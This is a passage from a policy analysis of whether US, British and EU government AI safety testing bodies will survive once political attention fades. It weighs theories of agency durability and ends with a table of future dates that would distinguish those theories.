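AI developers are the most obvious clientele. The centre's 2025 mission made it "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports. OpenAI has asked for more money for the centre. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supports the Senate bill to write the centre into law, as do two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*). In October 2026 a House member from each party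 proposed that NIST run a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure operators to write voluntary cybersecurity standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

On Horn's account, developers could reasonably support a permanent federal tester in return for avoiding fifty sets of state rules. The Great American AI Act draft combined money for the centre with a ban on state rules for frontier development. The narrower House bill left the states alone and offered the centre only a fifth as much, but two bills are weak evidence of such a trade.

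So far, developers haven't invested much that would lose its value if the centre closed. A testing agreement is easy to end, and companies can hire private evaluators instead. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also being encouraged to hire private evaluators. A company can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator, so private evaluation may suit developers better than a public body that publishes its findings.

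Security agencies need to know what models can do, and they have protected budgets and powerful supporters in Congress, but they also compete with CAISSI for testing work. The June 2026 order gave the design of the review scheme to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, and required them only to consult NIST and a few White House officials. The tests of cyber capabilities are to be classified. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations, so it could end up with the work that the security agencies do not want. If they take over the rest, government testing might become very durable while CAISSI declines.

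Insurers could be useful allies because they lose money when accidents happen. They helped to start Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products for fire risk since 1894. But that laboratory was private, and insurers could again pay for private testing. They would also lose money on AI accidents only if they covered them, and in 2025 some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Liability law could change their interest. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers. If insurers had to pay such claims, they would want independent evidence about which models are safe.

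Each group that might defend an AI safety body would probably protect only the work it uses. Developers want common standards and a helpful contact in Washington, but they have less use for a public report that one of their models is dangerous. Security agencies want to know about cyberattacks and weapons but prefer secrecy. Trucking firms similarly defended the Interstate Commerce Commission for a benefit its founders had never intended.

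A law could lock in the centre's changed purpose. At a hearing in January 2026, Obernolte argued that it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should establish the centre in law. But Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he called NIST's strength, MeriTalk reported. Supporters of safety testing could therefore win a permanent centre but lose the testing, unless the statute requires testing in detail.

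This would be a loss for some founders but perhaps not for others. When the British institute narrowed its remit, it let down people who had wanted it to study bias, but it may have helped those who had feared catastrophe, because security officials now share their interest in the most dangerous capabilities.

### What happens when attention fades

The theories disagree most about what happens to a body after public attention fades. On one view, the loss of attention protects it. Patashnik writes in Washington Monthly that laws usually pass while the media and activists are focused on a problem, and that afterwards even politicians who dislike a law may prefer to spend their energy elsewhere. The referendum study found the same inertia over a century. Downs thought that agencies founded during public excitement about a problem almost always outlast it, and gave the example of the Office of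 Economic Opportunity, created in 1964 to fight poverty.

The office he used as his example did not last. Richard Nixon began to dismantle it in 1973, and Congress replaced it with the Community Services Administration in 1975, then abolished that too in 1981. But Head Start, the preschool programme the office launched, had moved to another department and still exists.

On the opposite view, a body that depends on annual funding, or on the goodwill of whoever runs the executive, suffers when its supporters stop watching. Opponents can then weaken it without attacking it, by refusing a budget increase or leaving a post empty.

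When people lose interest, one arrangement can become more likely to survive and another less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a statutory duty ends only if someone repeals it, and the risk of repeal is 2% a year while people are paying attention. The duty has an 82% chance of lasting ten years. A separate body needs two favourable decisions a year, one on money and one on leadership. If each has a 97% chance of being favourable, the body has a 54% chance of lasting ten years. If attention fades, so that the yearly risk of repeal falls to 1% and the chance of each favourable decision falls to 95%, the duty's chance of lasting ten years rises to 90% and the body's falls to 36%.

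A statute doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the work. Congress provided by law for the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, but FedScoop reported that by February 2026 it had not held a public meeting since Trump took office. Neglect isn't always partisan. The Pentagon's council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, while Biden was still president, and did not resume until August 2025. It had no charter saying how often to meet, and the office behind it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO study described in The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026).

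The American centre is the most politically exposed of the three main testing bodies, because Congress votes on its money each year and the administration chooses its head, its mission and its place in the government. However, Congress often renews last year's funding when it cannot agree on a new budget, and a $10 million unit is hardly worth the trouble of closing. This inertia may explain why the centre's budget stayed the same for three years. But testing more capable models takes more people and computing power, so a flat budget can slowly reduce what the centre can do. The centre is still active. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's request, on 24 November 2026, for public comment on a draft about measuring how far AI helps people carry out particular tasks.

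Britain's institute faces fewer yearly budget decisions, but its legal basis is no firmer. The Treasury sets departments' budgets several years ahead, so the institute can expect some stability once its department has settled its share. A minister could still cut that share or merge the institute into another body without asking Parliament. The institute therefore depends more on ministers' interest than on public attention, and so far governments of both parties have supported it.

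The EU has the most protection against repeal. Its duties are in a regulation that is hard to amend, and it sets spending limits for seven years at a time. If attention faded, those duties would stay in force, but the AI Office could be left short of experts or the Commission could become reluctant to start a case against a large company. The likely failure in the EU is therefore weak enforcement, whereas in the US the body itself could shrink or change.

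These bodies may not go many years without renewed political attention. The referendum study found less persistence where interest in a policy was likely to grow after the vote, and interest in AI has grown. That attention could lead Congress to establish the American centre in statute. It could also reopen debate over the EU's rules, which their supporters would rather avoid.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

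Several dates in the next three years should help to separate these explanations.

| Date | What to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | Whether the outgoing Congress has codified the centre and blocked state rules in the same law | Both together would fit Horn's exchange and a departing majority's wish for insurance |
| Early February 2027 | Whether the Super Intelligence Force recommends keeping model testing at NIST or moving it to security agencies | A move would suggest that those agencies are rivals of the centre and not its clientele |
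| 1 October 2027 | Whether the centre's budget for the new fiscal year rises well above $10 million | A rise after a quiet year would point to a clientele; a rise only after an incident would point to attention |
| End of 2027 | Whether the centre has published safety results for a named American model | More money but no such results would suggest that its supporters had changed its purpose |
| August 2028 | Whether the Commission has used its powers against a developer in the first two years | Known breaches without action would show neglect under a secure statute |
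| 20 January 2029 | Whether a new president, if a Democrat, keeps the centre and its tasks | Survival without a statute would favour tolerance or clientele over formal insulation |
| By August 2029 | Whether the British institute survives the next general election if power changes hands | A second survival would strengthen de Figueiredo's account of parties that alternate |

If Congress fails to act by 3 January, that will reveal little, because the session was so short. A bill that passes in 2027 would reveal more, and its details would matter more than the vote. Moe's theory would gain support if opponents traded their votes for appeals, mandatory cost studies or easier political intervention. Horn's would gain support if developers backed a strong centre in return for relief from state law. Patashnik cites evidence in Washington Monthly that laws passed with votes from both parties are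 less likely to face repeal than laws passed just as narrowly by one party. A bill that Trahan passed without Republican votes would therefore be more vulnerable to repeal.

New York offers the closest comparison with the federal centre, because its office will deal with many of the same companies in the same years. The office has a statute and sits in a department that charges the firms it oversees. If the office keeps its staff and keeps publishing its yearly reports through a quiet period in which the federal centre shrinks, formal protection will look more valuable than Patashnik allows. If both decline together, the lack of an organised clientele will be the more likely cause. A federal law that overrides New York's would spoil the comparison.
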